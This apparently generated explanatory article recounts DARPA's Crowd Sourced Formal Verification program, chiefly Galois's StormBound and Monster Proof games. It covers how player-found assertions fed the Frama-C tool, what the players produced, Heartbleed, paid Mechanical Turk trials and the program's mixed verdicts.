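# Aaron Tomb, Galois and StormBound: DARPA's attempt to crowd-source software verification through games

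## Why DARPA tried to turn software proofs into games, 2010 to 2013

Crowd Sourced Formal Verification (CSFV) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative technology for the US military. From 2012 to 2015, DARPA paid five teams to turn pieces of software proofs into free online puzzle games. It hoped that players with no training in such proofs would supply steps that automatic proof tools could not find. The first five games opened to the public in late 2013 on a web portal called Verigames, and five others replaced them in May 2015.

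Galois, which specialises in the mathematical analysis of software, and the video game studio voidALPHA built two of the ten games, StormBound and Monster Proof. Aaron Tomb, who joined Galois in 2007, was a principal investigator there. His doctorate at the University of California, Santa Cruz, was on a technique for finding inconsistent assumptions in source code. In May 2014 he described the project to Luke Muehlhauser in *Aaron Tomb on crowd-sourced formal verification*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that researches AI safety.

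### Assertions, invariants and annotations

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, such as never writing outside an array (a row of numbered memory cells). A proof covers every input, while testing covers only the inputs tried. But the proof covers only the stated property, and the tool that produces it may contain bugs.

For example, a loop might fill an array of n cells, numbered 0 to n − 1. A counter i starts at 0. While i is less than n, the program writes to cell i and then adds 1 to i. The write is safe if 0 ≤ i < n when it happens. This condition is an assertion, a statement about a program's variables that is meant to be true whenever the program reaches a given point in the code. The loop's test guarantees that i < n. Proving that 0 ≤ i requires an invariant, which is an assertion that stays true on every pass through the loop. Here,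 0 ≤ i is itself an invariant. It is true at the start, because i is 0, and each pass keeps it true, because a pass only adds 1 to i. So it holds on every pass, however large n is.

Automatic tools find an invariant this simple without help. Real code is harder, partly because the C language does not record many of the facts on which a proof depends. For example, a C function may receive the address of an array and, separately, a number that is supposed to be the array's length. C does not link the two, so somebody has to state the connection in an annotation, which is an assertion or similar fact written into source code for a verification tool to use. A wrong guess usually does little harm, because the tool tries to prove the annotation too. A true annotation can still be useless, such as one stating that the counter above is never −7.

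Annotations from StormBound went to Frama-C, a tool that analyses C programs and attempts proofs about them. Tomb told Muehlhauser that the players' annotations were added to built-in definitions describing the absence of common security vulnerabilities, and that Frama-C then tried to prove that the code met them. He also said that writing annotations can take longer than writing the program, and that few people know the tools well enough to do it. Schiller and Ernst (2012), in *Reducing the Barriers to Writing Verified Specifications*, attribute the skill barrier to the complicated interactions between parts of a program and the poor interfaces of the tools; a game designer can hope to fix only the interfaces.

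### The price of a verified Linux

Drew Dean, the DARPA program manager who started CSFV, made the economic case for it in a November 2011 talk. According to his slides, *PROCEED and Crowd-sourced Formal Verification* (2011), programmers introduce one to five bugs per thousand lines of code. Formal verification can reduce that to between 0.1 and 0.5, but multiplies the cost of development by 2 to 100.

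Four years later Dean, Guarino and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned in Game Development for Crowdsourced Software Formal Verification*, worked out an example. Their yardstick was seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core that controls the hardware) of about 9,000 lines, whose verification took 11 person-years. The version of the Linux kernel from January 2008 had 8.9 million lines. If effort grows in proportion to length, then

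11 × 8,900,000 ÷ 9,000 ≈ 11,000 person-years.

The work would cost about $1 billion at $93,000 a year, the average salary of a software engineer in 2013. The world's estimated 4,000 experts in formal methods would have needed nearly three years to do it together. Linux grew by another 4.5 million lines in that time, and Dean and colleagues concluded that verification would never catch up.

By Dean and colleagues' own figures, 4,000 experts working at seL4's rate would verify about 3.3 million lines a year. Linux was growing by about 1.5 million, so the experts would catch up in roughly five years. They would fall short only if the effort grew faster than the number of lines, and Dean and colleagues did call the linear assumption optimistic. There are good reasons to expect faster growth. An assertion about one function often depends on what other functions guarantee, so a large program has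 more connections to reason about per line than a small one. Programmers also change old lines, which can break a finished proof. seL4's developers designed it with verification in mind, unlike those of Linux. The 11 person-years counted for seL4 also leave out 9 more spent building tools. Scaling those up too would nearly double the estimated effort, although the tools would not have to be rebuilt for every 9,000 lines.

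In another respect, the comparison overstates the work involved. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel meets its specification. CSFV had the much narrower aim of proving the absence of certain classes of flaws, which should need less work per line. The billion-dollar estimate is therefore the cost of a job that nobody in the program was proposing to do, though it still illustrates reasonably well how few experts there were for the amount of code.

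### What Rice's theorem leaves open

Better automatic tools could also have eased the shortage of experts, and Dean and colleagues granted that automation had helped a great deal with seL4. But they held that it could never be the full solution, citing Rice's theorem. The theorem, from 1953, concerns properties of what programs do when they run. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. Such a question is called undecidable. They reasoned that since full automation was impossible, it was natural to add human intuition.

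The theorem supports less than this, because it only rules out a single procedure that settles every program. A tool may still settle the particular program a user cares about, and one that sometimes fails to reach an answer may still do nearly all the useful work. The theorem also gives no reason to think that people can decide the cases that algorithms cannot. Where a proof exists within a tool's logic, a machine can in principle find it by trying candidates one after another, but the search can take too long. The practical question is therefore whether untrained people search for annotations better than the best available program does on the code at hand, and only an experiment can answer it.

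Researchers in the program were more cautious. Michael Ernst and Zoran Popović, who wrote the University of Washington's *Crowd-Sourced Program Verification* (2012), called it their "belief" that humans would use pattern-matching and higher-level reasoning to overcome the limits of automatic analysis, or at least pinpoint them. In *Verification Games* (2012), Dietl, Dietzel and colleagues wrote that humans "may have an edge", notably where a program is not verifiable, either because it has a bug or because it is correct for reasons the tool cannot handle. An expert would then have to examine whatever the crowd could not resolve, so the crowd would save effort by narrowing down the places to look. The abstract of Kestrel Technology's *CircuitBot* (2016) justifies the approach by noting that human experts can free an automatic solver when it gets stuck, although the players were not going to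 be experts.

Ernst and Popović also suggested watching the best players and using machine learning to copy their strategies, which could have made human players unnecessary.

### From a workshop to a portal

The idea for the games came out of a wider worry about who could use verification tools. On 15 and 16 November 2010, Microsoft Research hosted a workshop on "Usable Verification" in Redmond, Washington. According to the grant record on Grantome, a database of research funding, the technology's biggest challenge was becoming accessible to more people. The agenda, published by SRI International, set aside time for the role of automation "versus the human-in-the-loop" and for tools for beginners. In her position paper, Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed that many developers lack the skill in logic that verification requires (Wing 2010, *Usable Verification*).

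Dean and colleagues trace CSFV to conversations with Wing and Ernst that began at this workshop. Meanwhile, Regina Dugan, then director of DARPA, had expressed interest in applying crowdsourcing to computer security.

In April 2011 DARPA funded a feasibility study at the University of Washington, which ran until June 2012. The university already had experience with Foldit, a game in which players fold proteins. The team started with a single 100-line program and spent several months translating programs into puzzles by hand. The prototype dealt with one kind of error, the use of a null pointer (an address that leads nowhere). According to the final report, automatic translation remained unfinished, user testing was limited, and motivating large groups to play was critical future work. The study had shown that a verification task can be made into a game, but not whether a crowd would play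 it or play it better than a program could.

DARPA went ahead with CSFV before the study ended. Dean presented the program in public on 7 November 2011, and later that month the agency gave notice of a call for proposals. Gianchandani (2011) reproduced the notice in *DARPA May Pursue Crowdsourced Software Testing*. When a verification tool needed human help, software would turn the open problem into a game, store the players' solutions in a database and convert them back into annotations that the tool could use to continue. DARPA wanted games and, where necessary, modifications to existing verification tools, but no new tools. The call, *Crowd Sourced Formal Verification (CSFV)* (2011), followed on 21 December, with proposals due in March 2012. The teams first met in Monterey, California, that July.

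Raytheon BBN Technologies' *Proof by Games* (2016) dates the public launch to 15 November 2013. DARPA announced the portal on 4 December. DARPA's *Verigames Portal Offers the Chance to Do Serious IT Security While Playing* (2013) states the hypothesis that large numbers of non-experts playing games could perform formal verification faster and more cost-effectively than "conventional processes", meaning specially trained engineers going through software by hand. The comparison matters because a crowd might cost less than the engineers and still do worse than an improved automatic tool.

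### How the other four games encoded a proof

Every team had to generate its levels automatically from existing code, one puzzle from each piece, and hide that code from players. Logas, Vallejos and colleagues explain in *Visualizing Loops and Data Structures in Xylem* that teams could not show even small snippets, in case a malicious player used them. Beyond these requirements, the four teams other than Galois and voidALPHA took quite different approaches.

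**CircuitBot**, from Kestrel Technology, Texas Tech University and Left Brain Games, dealt with pointers, which are C variables that hold memory addresses. Players linked robots on a distant landing site, and each link meant that one memory location may hold the address of another. Once the links satisfied all the constraints that an analysis tool had extracted from the code, the tool could use the links to look for writes past the end of an array, or to rule them out.

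**Flow Jam**, from the University of Washington, used Java's type system, the rules about what kind of value each variable may hold. If a program contains the assignment "x = y", x must be allowed to hold anything that y can hold, and a large program yields a network of such constraints. Players adjusted the elements of the network until no conflicts remained. A solved level was a set of annotations proving that the code was free of one type of vulnerability.

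**Ghost Map**, from Raytheon BBN Technologies and partners, started with paths through a program that seemed to lead to a known kind of mistake, such as locking the same resource twice without unlocking it in between. The tool that found these paths ignored the values of variables, so many of the paths could never occur in a real run. The player split junctions in a diagram of the program to separate the paths, then proposed a connection to delete. An automatic solver checked that no real run could follow that connection.

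SRI International led **Xylem**, and the University of California, Santa Cruz, designed it. Players looked for loop invariants by studying a plant in successive phases of growth and writing equations that were true in every phase. Each phase represented one pass through a loop, and the number of flowers of each colour represented the value of a variable on that pass. In an example from Logas and colleagues, one variable takes the values 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 while another takes 6, 24, 384 and 98,304, so a player could have noticed that three times the first always equals twice the second. The verification tool still had to check the equation, because holding on four passes does not prove that it holds on a fifth.

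StormBound shared Xylem's aim of finding invariants. Its designers took the equations away and showed players symbols on a grid instead.

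## StormBound, December 2013 to mid-2014: how it worked and what players produced

Galois and voidALPHA had worked on StormBound for about 18 months by the time it opened. Aaron Cammarata, voidALPHA's chief creative officer, told The Escapist, an online games magazine, that the team had a basic link between the game and the proof tool after three months. A player could load a level straight from the verification server, solve it and send the answer back. Finding a game that people might enjoy took longer, and the team built and threw away three or four concepts.

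### From a running program to a puzzle

Jef Bell, a colleague of Tomb's at Galois, explained the method in a blog post that Muehlhauser quoted at length in the interview. The team first chose the properties it wanted to prove, such as the absence of writes outside an array. It then identified the code points, the places in the source code where one of these properties has to hold. A typical program has a great many of them, and it is often hard to work out exactly what must be true at each one.

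Next, the team ran the program many times in scenarios that resembled real use. Whenever a run reached one of the chosen points, extra instructions in the code recorded the trace data, which are the values of the variables available at that point.

Software from Galois automatically generated each level from all the snapshots of one point in the code. The game displayed the data as symbols streaming through a windstorm, in a fantasy world of brass machinery and glowing runes. Players could experiment with the symbols until they noticed something all the snapshots had in common, and they described it by casting a "spell", which amounted to an assertion. The basic patterns had names such as Stack, Above and Tangle, and players could combine them into compound ones.

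Software then pooled different players' assertions about the same level and passed them to Frama-C as annotations. In their StormBound part of the paper by Dean and colleagues, Cammarata and Tomb describe the pooled assertions as a sketch of the program's "normal operation" that served as hints for the proof tools. The sketch is limited to normal operation because the trace data cover only what happened in the test runs.

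### An invented example

The following made-up C function sets the first `len` cells of an array to zero. Suppose the array has `size` cells.

```c
void clear_start(char *a, int size, int len)
{
    for (int i = 0; i < len; i++)
        a[i] = 0;
}
```

Suppose also that five test runs produced these values at the start of the function:

| Run | `size` | `len` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
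| 3 | 32 | 10 |
| 4 | 64 | 28 |
| 5 | 64 | 64 |

In every row, `len` is no greater than `size`. The proof needs exactly this fact. The loop guarantees that 0 ≤ i < `len` at each write, so if `len` ≤ `size`, then

0 ≤ i < `len` ≤ `size`,

and every write lands inside the array. A StormBound player would have seen symbols instead of these numbers, but the spell would have had the same meaning.

The table fits other patterns too. Every value of `len` is even. If that is a coincidence in the five runs, the assertion is false and Frama-C will not be able to prove it. Every value of `size` is a power of two. This may well be true of the whole program, if the programmer only creates arrays of 16, 32 or 64 cells, and Frama-C may be able to prove it. But it puts no limit on `len`, so it doesn't help with the proof.

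Even `len` ≤ `size` is only a candidate until Frama-C proves that no call to `clear_start` passes a `len` greater than `size`. Suppose one caller takes `len` from a network message. If the testers sent only well-formed messages, the table above would look the same, but an attacker could send a `len` of 1,000 for an array of 16 cells. The proof would correctly fail at that call, and the player would have found a rule that the programmer relied on but never enforced.

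Bell argued for using people because computers "aren't always good at finding these 'things in common'", whereas humans are very good at seeing patterns. The invented example does not support his argument, since a program that compared the two columns would immediately find `len` ≤ `size`. People could help only with harder patterns, such as those that involve several variables and have too many possible formulas for a program to try.

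### How many people played, and what they solved

According to Cammarata and Tomb, 10,650 people tried StormBound, 7,264 of them in the three weeks after its launch in December 2013. About 150 more tried it each week until June 2014, when the number fell to almost zero. Only 2,048 players, or 19%, finished the sixth tutorial, after which they began to work on real code. Cammarata and Tomb compared this with the roughly 3% of players who typically pay in commercial free-to-play games, and suggested that people who wanted to contribute to science might be more willing to persist. The comparison makes StormBound look better than it should, because players could finish the tutorial without spending money.

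Players produced 142,711 valid assertions in 2,919 hours of play, or about one every 74 seconds. An assertion counted as valid if it solved a level, whether or not it helped with a proof. The total playing time equals about a year and a half of full-time work by one person, so the large crowd contributed a modest amount of labour.

A level could be verified only if at least one player had submitted an answer for it. Players submitted answers for 4,361 of the 6,523 levels, about two thirds.

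Cammarata and Tomb then estimated how much of the proof work each contributor had done:

| Contributor | Share of the work |
|---|---|
| Automatic tools as they stood at the start | about 19% |
| Improvements to those tools during the program | about 15% |
| Levels solved with players' help | about 15% |
| Not completed | about 51% |

Players completed 22% of the tasks that the team's improved tools had left over, which is a real contribution. But the engineers made just as much progress by improving the tools, and their improvements can be reused on other programs without recruiting anybody. About half of the work was still unfinished.

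These percentages count properties that the team checked in isolation, which Cammarata and Tomb called a weakness. In the invented function, for example, the write taken alone is safe once somebody supplies the assertion that `len` ≤ `size`, but in a whole program every caller must also respect that limit. A high percentage therefore doesn't mean that anybody has verified the whole program.

### Why the lines per hour mislead

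The code that the team set out to verify came to about 300,000 lines. Cammarata and Tomb reported that players "touched" about 103 lines per hour of play and helped to verify 15.4. The arithmetic behind both numbers is simple:

300,000 ÷ 2,919 ≈ 103

15% of 300,000 ÷ 2,919 ≈ 15.4

The first calculation divides the entire code base by the hours of play, but players gave no answer on a third of the levels. If each level represented the same amount of code, counting only the answered levels would lower the rate to about 69 lines per hour. The second calculation equates 15% of the proof work with 15% of the lines, although some lines need no proof of this kind and others need several.

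Cammarata and Tomb explained the gap between the two rates by noting that players could easily waste effort on assertions that did not help a proof. Some of the gap must have other causes, since the tools did about a third of the work without help from players.

Experts verified the seL4 kernel at about 0.4 lines per hour, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours. StormBound's rate of 15.4 lines per hour is almost 40 times as high, but the two rates measure different work. The experts completed a full proof, while the players helped to settle isolated and much simpler properties in code that remained unverified. The hours of play also leave out the time the team spent building the game and improving the tools.

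### Tomb's own assessment in May 2014

By the time of the interview, players had described more than 100,000 patterns. Muehlhauser asked whether they had found anything that would have been very hard to find by automated search. Tomb gave no example and said the assertions had in general been "relatively simple, and likely discoverable using automated techniques".

This answer changes what the players' 15% shows. If a program could have found most of the same assertions, that share reflects work the team had not yet automated, and is little evidence of whether human intuition was necessary. Cammarata and Tomb's later account supports that possibility. They wrote that StormBound had used rather little automatic solving, and that they discovered how to automate certain kinds of solution as development went on. Neither they nor Tomb in the interview reported testing this directly by having a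 program search the same trace data for patterns and comparing its assertions with the players'.

Tomb explained that the game let players describe only a fairly restricted class of assertions. The team had realized that it needed other kinds of result, which the interface did not encourage and in a few cases did not allow. StormBound therefore did not show that untrained people are incapable of producing them.

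Muehlhauser also asked how one would know whether StormBound, or CSFV as a whole, had succeeded. Tomb declined to speak for DARPA, but he thought completion had a fairly clear measure for a particular piece of software: given the code and the desired properties, the verification tool either completes the proof or does not. The question for StormBound was whether players could supply the annotations Frama-C needed to finish the proof. So far they had found some useful ones but missed others that a complete proof would need.

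This test is better than counting assertions or levels with an answer, but it is demanding because one missing annotation can prevent a proof from being completed, even after players have contributed hundreds of true statements. StormBound had not passed it as of May 2014. Tomb hoped that a second version would do better by giving players more context about the verification goal.

### Heartbleed and the meaning of a failed proof

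A month before the interview, the public had learned of Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, the library that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. OpenSSL let a computer check that a connection was still alive by sending a short message and asking for it back. The request included a length for the message, which OpenSSL never compared with the real length. An attacker could send three bytes, give the length as 65,535, and receive the three bytes followed by tens of thousands more from the server's memory, which might include passwords or secret keys.

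Tomb said formal verification would have caught the bug, in the sense that any sound tool able to prove the absence of undefined behaviour in C, such as Frama-C, would have failed to prove OpenSSL safe. Undefined behaviour covers operations for which the C language prescribes no result, including reads and writes outside an array. A sound tool never accepts a program that has an error of the kind it checks for. Depending on the tool, Tomb said, the failed proof might not have identified the nature of the bug, but it would at least have shown that there was one and roughly where.

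John Regehr, a computer scientist at the University of Utah whose writing on Heartbleed was recommended by Tomb, later made the same claim, but with a condition. He wrote that sound analysis of the affected version of OpenSSL would certainly have exposed the bug, as long as the analysis covered the faulty code. Several unsound analysis tools had examined OpenSSL by early 2014, and none had found the bug. Regehr was working at the time for TrustInSoft, which had used sound analysis to verify PolarSSL, a smaller encryption library.

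His description of that work also shows that Tomb's answer was a little too strong. The tool raises an alarm whenever it fails to prove that an operation is safe, and somebody then has to investigate whether the cause is a defect in the code or imprecision in the analysis. On a large program without annotations, the alarm for Heartbleed could have been one of a great many, most of them false. Annotations from players would have made it easier to notice by removing false alarms around it. Regehr expected a similar report on OpenSSL to take at least four times the effort of the one on PolarSSL.

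Heartbleed also closely resembles the invented example, because in both cases the program uses a length without checking it. In recordings of ordinary traffic, the stated length would probably never have exceeded the real one. A player could have cast a spell stating this pattern, and Frama-C would then have been unable to prove it. DARPA (2013) had procedures ready for notifying the organisation responsible for the software if play revealed harmful code.

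### Why players gave up

One of the faults Cammarata and Tomb acknowledged was that players could not learn quickly whether they had helped. A spell might describe the data correctly, but finding out whether the assertion was useful to a proof could take days. The game awarded points in the meantime, and some players scored very highly by submitting large numbers of useless answers because the game had indicated that they were doing well. These players were trying to help, and the team saw none of the cheating or sabotage it had worried about.

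Soon after the launch, Cammarata had described a more interactive process to The Escapist. If a solution turned out not to be what the verification needed, the server changed the level and notified the player of a "Fuse Breach", and the player could go back and refine the answer. This account is compatible with the later complaint about delays, because Cammarata also said that a solution stayed "active" until the server accepted or rejected it, and many players may have left by then.

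The team also had no reliable way to tell how difficult a level was. Designers of ordinary puzzle games know the solutions and can arrange levels from easy to hard, but nobody knew the solutions to StormBound's levels. Size was a poor guide, since a small level could be impossible and a very large one might need only a single action. The server could do little more than hold back levels that required techniques a player had not yet learned. Some levels had no solution, and players could have confirmed this only by trying every assertion the interface allowed, which could take hours or days.

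As a result, players met a sudden jump in difficulty, which the team called "The Bump". The designers had made the tutorial levels by hand to be clear, while the real levels came from code that programmers had written for other purposes. The only remedy that helped even slightly was to make players fairly skilled before they saw real data, which took 30 to 60 minutes of tutorials. Many players found that frustrating and left.

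Hiding the mathematics made the tutorials even harder. The team wanted to "completely hide the math" so that a casual audience could make assertions without seeing a number, so the writers explained the logic of the puzzles in the vocabulary of the fantasy world. Some players told Cammarata as early as the launch that the invented names made the game harder to learn, and people who had come for a role-playing adventure found it a chore. Cammarata and Tomb later concluded that players "just wanted to know what everything actually 'was'", so that they could work with it.

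Most players who stayed did so because they liked the idea of being citizen scientists. Because StormBound hid the science, they had little sense of what they had achieved. The team later made the mathematics fully visible in Monster Proof, but many players who wanted to contribute to science did not want to learn any. They skipped or skimmed the tutorials and then complained that they did not understand the game. Cammarata and Tomb admitted that they had no great solution to this.

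## The second round and the program's verdict, 2015

Monster Proof, the second game by Galois and voidALPHA, opened to the public on 27 May 2015 along with new games from the other four teams. Like StormBound, it collected assertions from players, but the team reversed most of the design. StormBound's players had searched recorded values for patterns without knowing which patterns a proof needed. Monster Proof started with the property to be proved and asked players for the missing steps.

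### Working backwards from the property

For each block of code, the team's software worked out the weakest precondition, which is the least that must be true before the block runs for the property to hold. If a block consists only of the statement x = x + 1, and x must be less than 10 afterwards, the weakest precondition is x < 9. Requiring x < 5 would also be enough, but it would rule out safe starting values.

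Players then had to prove the precondition by transforming it according to fixed rules and adding facts to it. In their part of the paper by Dean and colleagues, Cammarata and Tomb give a deliberately trivial example. The player has to prove a < c, and b < c is already known. If a < b is an invariant, then

a < b < c,

so a < c follows. The player's contribution is a < b, and the verification software still has to fit it into a proof of the whole program.

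The invented function `clear_start` has the same form. Each write requires i < `size`, and the loop's test guarantees i < `len`, so the missing condition is `len` ≤ `size`. A player working backwards has no reason to propose that `len` is always even, as a StormBound player might have done, because that doesn't help prove i < `size`. The proof still depends on every caller meeting the missing condition.

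Each level now had a visible goal, so players knew immediately whether they had reached it, instead of waiting days as in StormBound. Cartoon monsters stood for the variables, but the game showed the logic openly. Cammarata and Tomb expected this to put some people off but satisfy those who stayed. They also automated everything they could, and worried that this would leave only very hard levels.

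Some levels still had no solution. A player who suspected this could "bang a gavel" and place a bet on it, which went to anyone who later solved the level. The bets discouraged players from giving up too soon. Once three players had reported a level as unsolvable, the team rewarded them and set the level aside for an expert. The reports gave the expert a short list of places to look, but they didn't prove that a level was unsolvable. Even an unsolvable level may reflect a limit of the game's rules rather than a fault in the code.

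### What the reviewers found

According to Charles River Analytics' *Crowd Sourced Formal Verification* (2016), the final report of the company that ran the portal, game design specialists reviewed all five games, and the testing service YouEye tried them on recruited users. YouEye ran its tests at the same time as a limited release in April 2015. Many teams changed their games before the public launch, so players may not have encountered every fault described here.

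The reviewers liked Monster Proof's humour and found its puzzles satisfying to solve. They thought the tutorial videos explained the ideas clearly, but that the lessons came too quickly, with too little practice between them, and that players could not easily look anything up afterwards. YouEye's testers also found that the tutorials took too long and required players to remember too much. The reviewers wrote that the jump from tutorials to real levels, which had driven players away from StormBound, "remains problematic".

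Expressions such as `B[Bull[O[HornedSkull->1]]]` were part of the trouble, and the reviewers suggested letting players replace each one with a single picture. Players could easily delete a whole equation by accident, and there was no undo command. The betting screen did not show whether a bet was active. The reviewers also suspected a fault in one level, where the game supplied the fact that 1 + S ≤ A[B]. Given that fact, X + A[B] ≤ QRS implies X + 1 + S ≤ QRS, but the game apparently did not accept this. A player who had reasoned correctly might well conclude that the level was impossible.

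Charles River also analysed records of play. Monster Proof's players used new tools mostly when the game introduced them, and less as time went on. Players who didn't use the tools tended to struggle, abandon levels and leave. The tools may not be what kept people playing, since a player who understood the logic would have been more likely both to use them and to stay. The game depended on people becoming skilled, but players generally did not complete more levels per session as they gained experience.

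Monster Proof's largest reported output came from people the program paid to look for software bugs. TopCoder, a company with a large community of freelance programmers, ran a "bug hunt" for each of the five games. It paid only for faults found in real levels, so participants had to get past the tutorials. They completed 4,503 levels of Monster Proof and reported 25 valid faults. The other games' totals were much lower, such as 1,660 levels of Paradox and 79 of Ghost Map: Hyperspace, but each Monster Proof level took relatively little work.

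Each of these 4,503 completed levels supplies a step that the software may or may not be able to combine with others into a proof about a program. Tomb had proposed judging StormBound by whether players supplied enough annotations to complete a proof. Charles River's figures cover only levels, so they cannot show whether Monster Proof passed that test.

### Giving players an automatic solver

The other teams also changed their approach. Most had tried to attract casual players in the first round but found that the useful players were people interested in mathematics or in the scientific purpose. During the first nine months of Xylem, for example, the top 20 players submitted 1,754 invariants. The second-round games targeted such "citizen scientists" and left more of the routine work to automatic solvers.

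**Paradox**, the University of Washington's successor to Flow Jam, showed the change most clearly. Each variable in a level could be true or false, and the player tried to violate as few constraints as possible. For example, if one constraint required x to be false and another required x to be false or y to be true, setting x to false would satisfy both, whatever y was. Real levels were far too large to solve one variable at a time, so players swept a "paintbrush" across part of the network and a solver worked on the area they painted. Players mainly chose which areas to solve and in what order.

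In **Dynamakr**, Kestrel Technology's replacement for CircuitBot, a solver handled individual levels while the player decided which ones to combine. **Ghost Map: Hyperspace** added clues about where the program reads and writes its variables, as well as a combat game to occupy players while the solver checked their proposals. **Binary Fission**, which replaced Xylem, offered up to a hundred ready-made filters for separating coloured particles. Players guided a search through candidate invariants by choosing among these filters, and no longer had to write equations.

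Kestrel Technology had expected people to help when its solver got stuck in an endless loop, but it reported that the predicted loops "did not materialize" in repeated runs before work on Dynamakr began. The CircuitBot team had also looked for clever orders in which to apply the constraints and found none significantly faster than brute force. The original reason for involving people in this game had therefore largely disappeared before the second round opened.

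### Proofs completed with players' help

The University of Washington had the best evidence that a game could contribute to a finished proof. Its final report, Michael Ernst's *Verification Games: Crowd-Sourced Formal Verification* (2016), describes work on Hadoop-common, about 100,000 lines of Java from a widely used data-processing system. The team first proved by hand that an attacker could not insert instructions into the commands that the program sends to the operating system. The manual proof revealed five missing checks. After fixing these bugs, the team proved the property again with annotations taken from completed game levels.

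The second proof shows that the whole process worked, from code to puzzle and back to an annotation that a tool could check, but not that the process needed players. The team had proved another property of Hadoop-common, concerning the use of locks, with its automatic tools alone. Its software could also send the same constraints to either players or an ordinary solver, but Ernst listed a comparison of the two as future work.

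To compare the game with a human expert, the team had two developers each annotate the same program until the tool could verify it. One started from bare source code and the other from players' results. Dean and colleagues describe this as a test on Hadoop, but the more detailed final report identifies the program as Nexus-SS, a system of about 46,000 lines for storing software. The tool had to verify that Nexus-SS contained no passwords or keys written directly into its code, which required 23 annotations.

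| Starting point | Checking by machine | Work by the developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare source code | 7 minutes | 38 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Players' results | 3 minutes | 1 minute | 4 minutes |

All 23 annotations from the game were correct, so the second developer only had to confirm them. But each condition had only one developer, so some of the difference may be due to the individuals. The times also leave out the hours of play and the computing needed to generate the levels. Ernst concluded that the approach could dramatically reduce an expert's time "and therefore the overall cost". The evidence makes the time saving plausible, but judging the overall cost would require knowing how much was spent elsewhere to save the 41 minutes. An automatic solver that produced the same annotations would also have saved that time.

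Ghost Map's proofs were smaller. Raytheon BBN Technologies counted 2,592 "proof artifacts" from thousands of players. The team had originally aimed at the Linux kernel and BIND, a program that translates internet names into numerical addresses, but its method did not work on software of that size. One difficulty was that a flaw may involve many distant parts of a program, so small puzzles can miss it, but large ones overwhelm the player.

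BBN described a case where a player's choice could matter. A short program goes through a loop an unknown number of times, taking a lock on even-numbered passes and releasing it on odd-numbered ones. It starts at pass 0 with the lock free, so it never takes the lock twice in a row. A tool that rules out suspicious paths one by one can keep finding another that goes through the loop once more. CPAchecker, which BBN considered the best free tool of its kind, could not verify the program with its default settings. A Ghost Map player could verify it by splitting the diagram in the right places. The example shows a weakness in one automatic method, though other settings or another tool might have avoided it. It comes from BBN's engineers, not from records of actual play.

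### Hours of play or skill

The University of Washington had once suggested studying the best players and teaching their strategies to a machine. In August and September 2015 the program invited leading players, whom it called "gurus", to be observed and interviewed. Charles River found no strategy worth teaching or automating. The gurus had contributed the most because they had played the most, and some of their habits did not help them. Winners of a contest that summer, interviewed online in October, had also relied on brute force.

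Raytheon BBN drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same meetings, writing that gurus played "much differently" and that casual players "simply don't stand a chance". The two accounts are compatible if gurus understood the game far better than most people but had no particular method. Each event had only one guru, and both gurus specialised in Ghost Map: Hyperspace, so the finding is little evidence about Monster Proof, which made quite different demands.

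### The Mechanical Turk trial

In the summer of 2015, three teams offered their puzzles as paid work on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. The trial included Paradox, Ghost Map: Hyperspace and a version of Dynamakr called VIPER. Monster Proof did not take part.

| Puzzle | Pay | Paid workers | Free players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradox | 1 cent for the tutorials, then 10 cents a level plus a bonus of up to $1.25 | 10 to 20 solutions per level within 48 hours | A few weeks for the same number |
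| Ghost Map: Hyperspace | 1 cent for the tutorial, then $1 a level | Every level on offer finished in under a day | Sometimes no proofs for weeks |
| VIPER / Dynamakr | 15 cents to $2 for a batch of levels | Many workers, the best nearly as productive as the best registered players | Few registered players, but the most productive individuals |

Paradox provides the fairest comparison, because Ernst's team gave paid workers and free players identical levels. Each group earned about half of the high scores, and both were equally willing to lower their score temporarily to look for a better solution. Free players tended to reach their best score sooner within a session. The advantage of paid workers was therefore their number, since payment attracted enough people to the puzzles and the games alone had not.

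The workers also cost little. They earned a Paradox bonus of 25 cents for every five minutes in which they kept improving the score. Someone who earned the maximum in 25 minutes received $1.35 including the basic payment, or $3.24 an hour. That was less than half the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. At $1.35 each, 20 solutions to one level would have cost $27 before any fee to Amazon.

VIPER was a bare display of numbers and coloured panels. Workers searched for groups of levels in which they could add new links between memory locations, and earned money only if they reached a target. Kestrel reported that thousands of people looked at the task and returned it. The median productive session at the $1 rate lasted more than 36 minutes, which works out at roughly $1.60 an hour. Workers who solved nothing spent a total of more than 17 hours on the task without pay.

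Kestrel warned against comparing VIPER strictly with Dynamakr. The two had loaded different parts of the code, and the analysis did not separate the solver's contribution from the players'. BBN's workers quickly finished all the available levels, but those levels came from small programs, and BBN said the open question was how far the work could scale up.

The paid crowd also had a cheaper competitor. Kestrel built an automatic solver, Arcweaver, that applied the rules of its games by brute force on rented computers. Kestrel estimated that it could settle 10,000 memory-safety conditions an hour for 10 cents, at which rate 350 conditions cost about a third of a cent. Experts working at 3.27 lines an hour, with ten conditions per line and a cost of $200 an hour, would need

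350 ÷ 32.7 × $200 ≈ $2,141.

Kestrel printed $21,406.73 for the same calculation, ten times the correct figure. Even the corrected cost is far higher than the machine's, which is less than a cent. The solver cannot settle every condition that an expert can, but it left the crowd with little routine work.

### What the verdicts measured

Publicity and prizes helped much less than payment. According to Charles River, a BBC article in July greatly increased play and solutions across the portal, but Kestrel saw many visitors to Dynamakr and no additional results. A two-week contest began late that month. Funding rules prevented the organisers from offering cash, so winners received recognition on the website and an online meeting with the developers. More people logged in, but the effect on play was negligible. Only one person made progress in Ghost Map: Hyperspace during the contest, and only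 two did in Dynamakr. Monster Proof and Binary Fission did better, chiefly because their winners gave the developers detailed feedback.

Dean and colleagues presented their assessment in August 2015, while the second round was still running. They wrote that the program had "mixed success" in demonstrating the potential of crowdsourcing, based on the solutions players had contributed towards proofs and what the teams had learned about designing such games. Dean had by then moved from DARPA to SRI International, and the paper carries a notice that it does not represent official views.

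Charles River was more enthusiastic about its own part of the program, which was to run the website, release the games and test ways to attract players. It called this work "a strong success". It called the Mechanical Turk trial "a resounding success" and concluded that paid crowd work was more effective than the games. It based this comparison on how much work people completed, how quickly and at what price, and good results on those measures would not mean that the target software had been verified.

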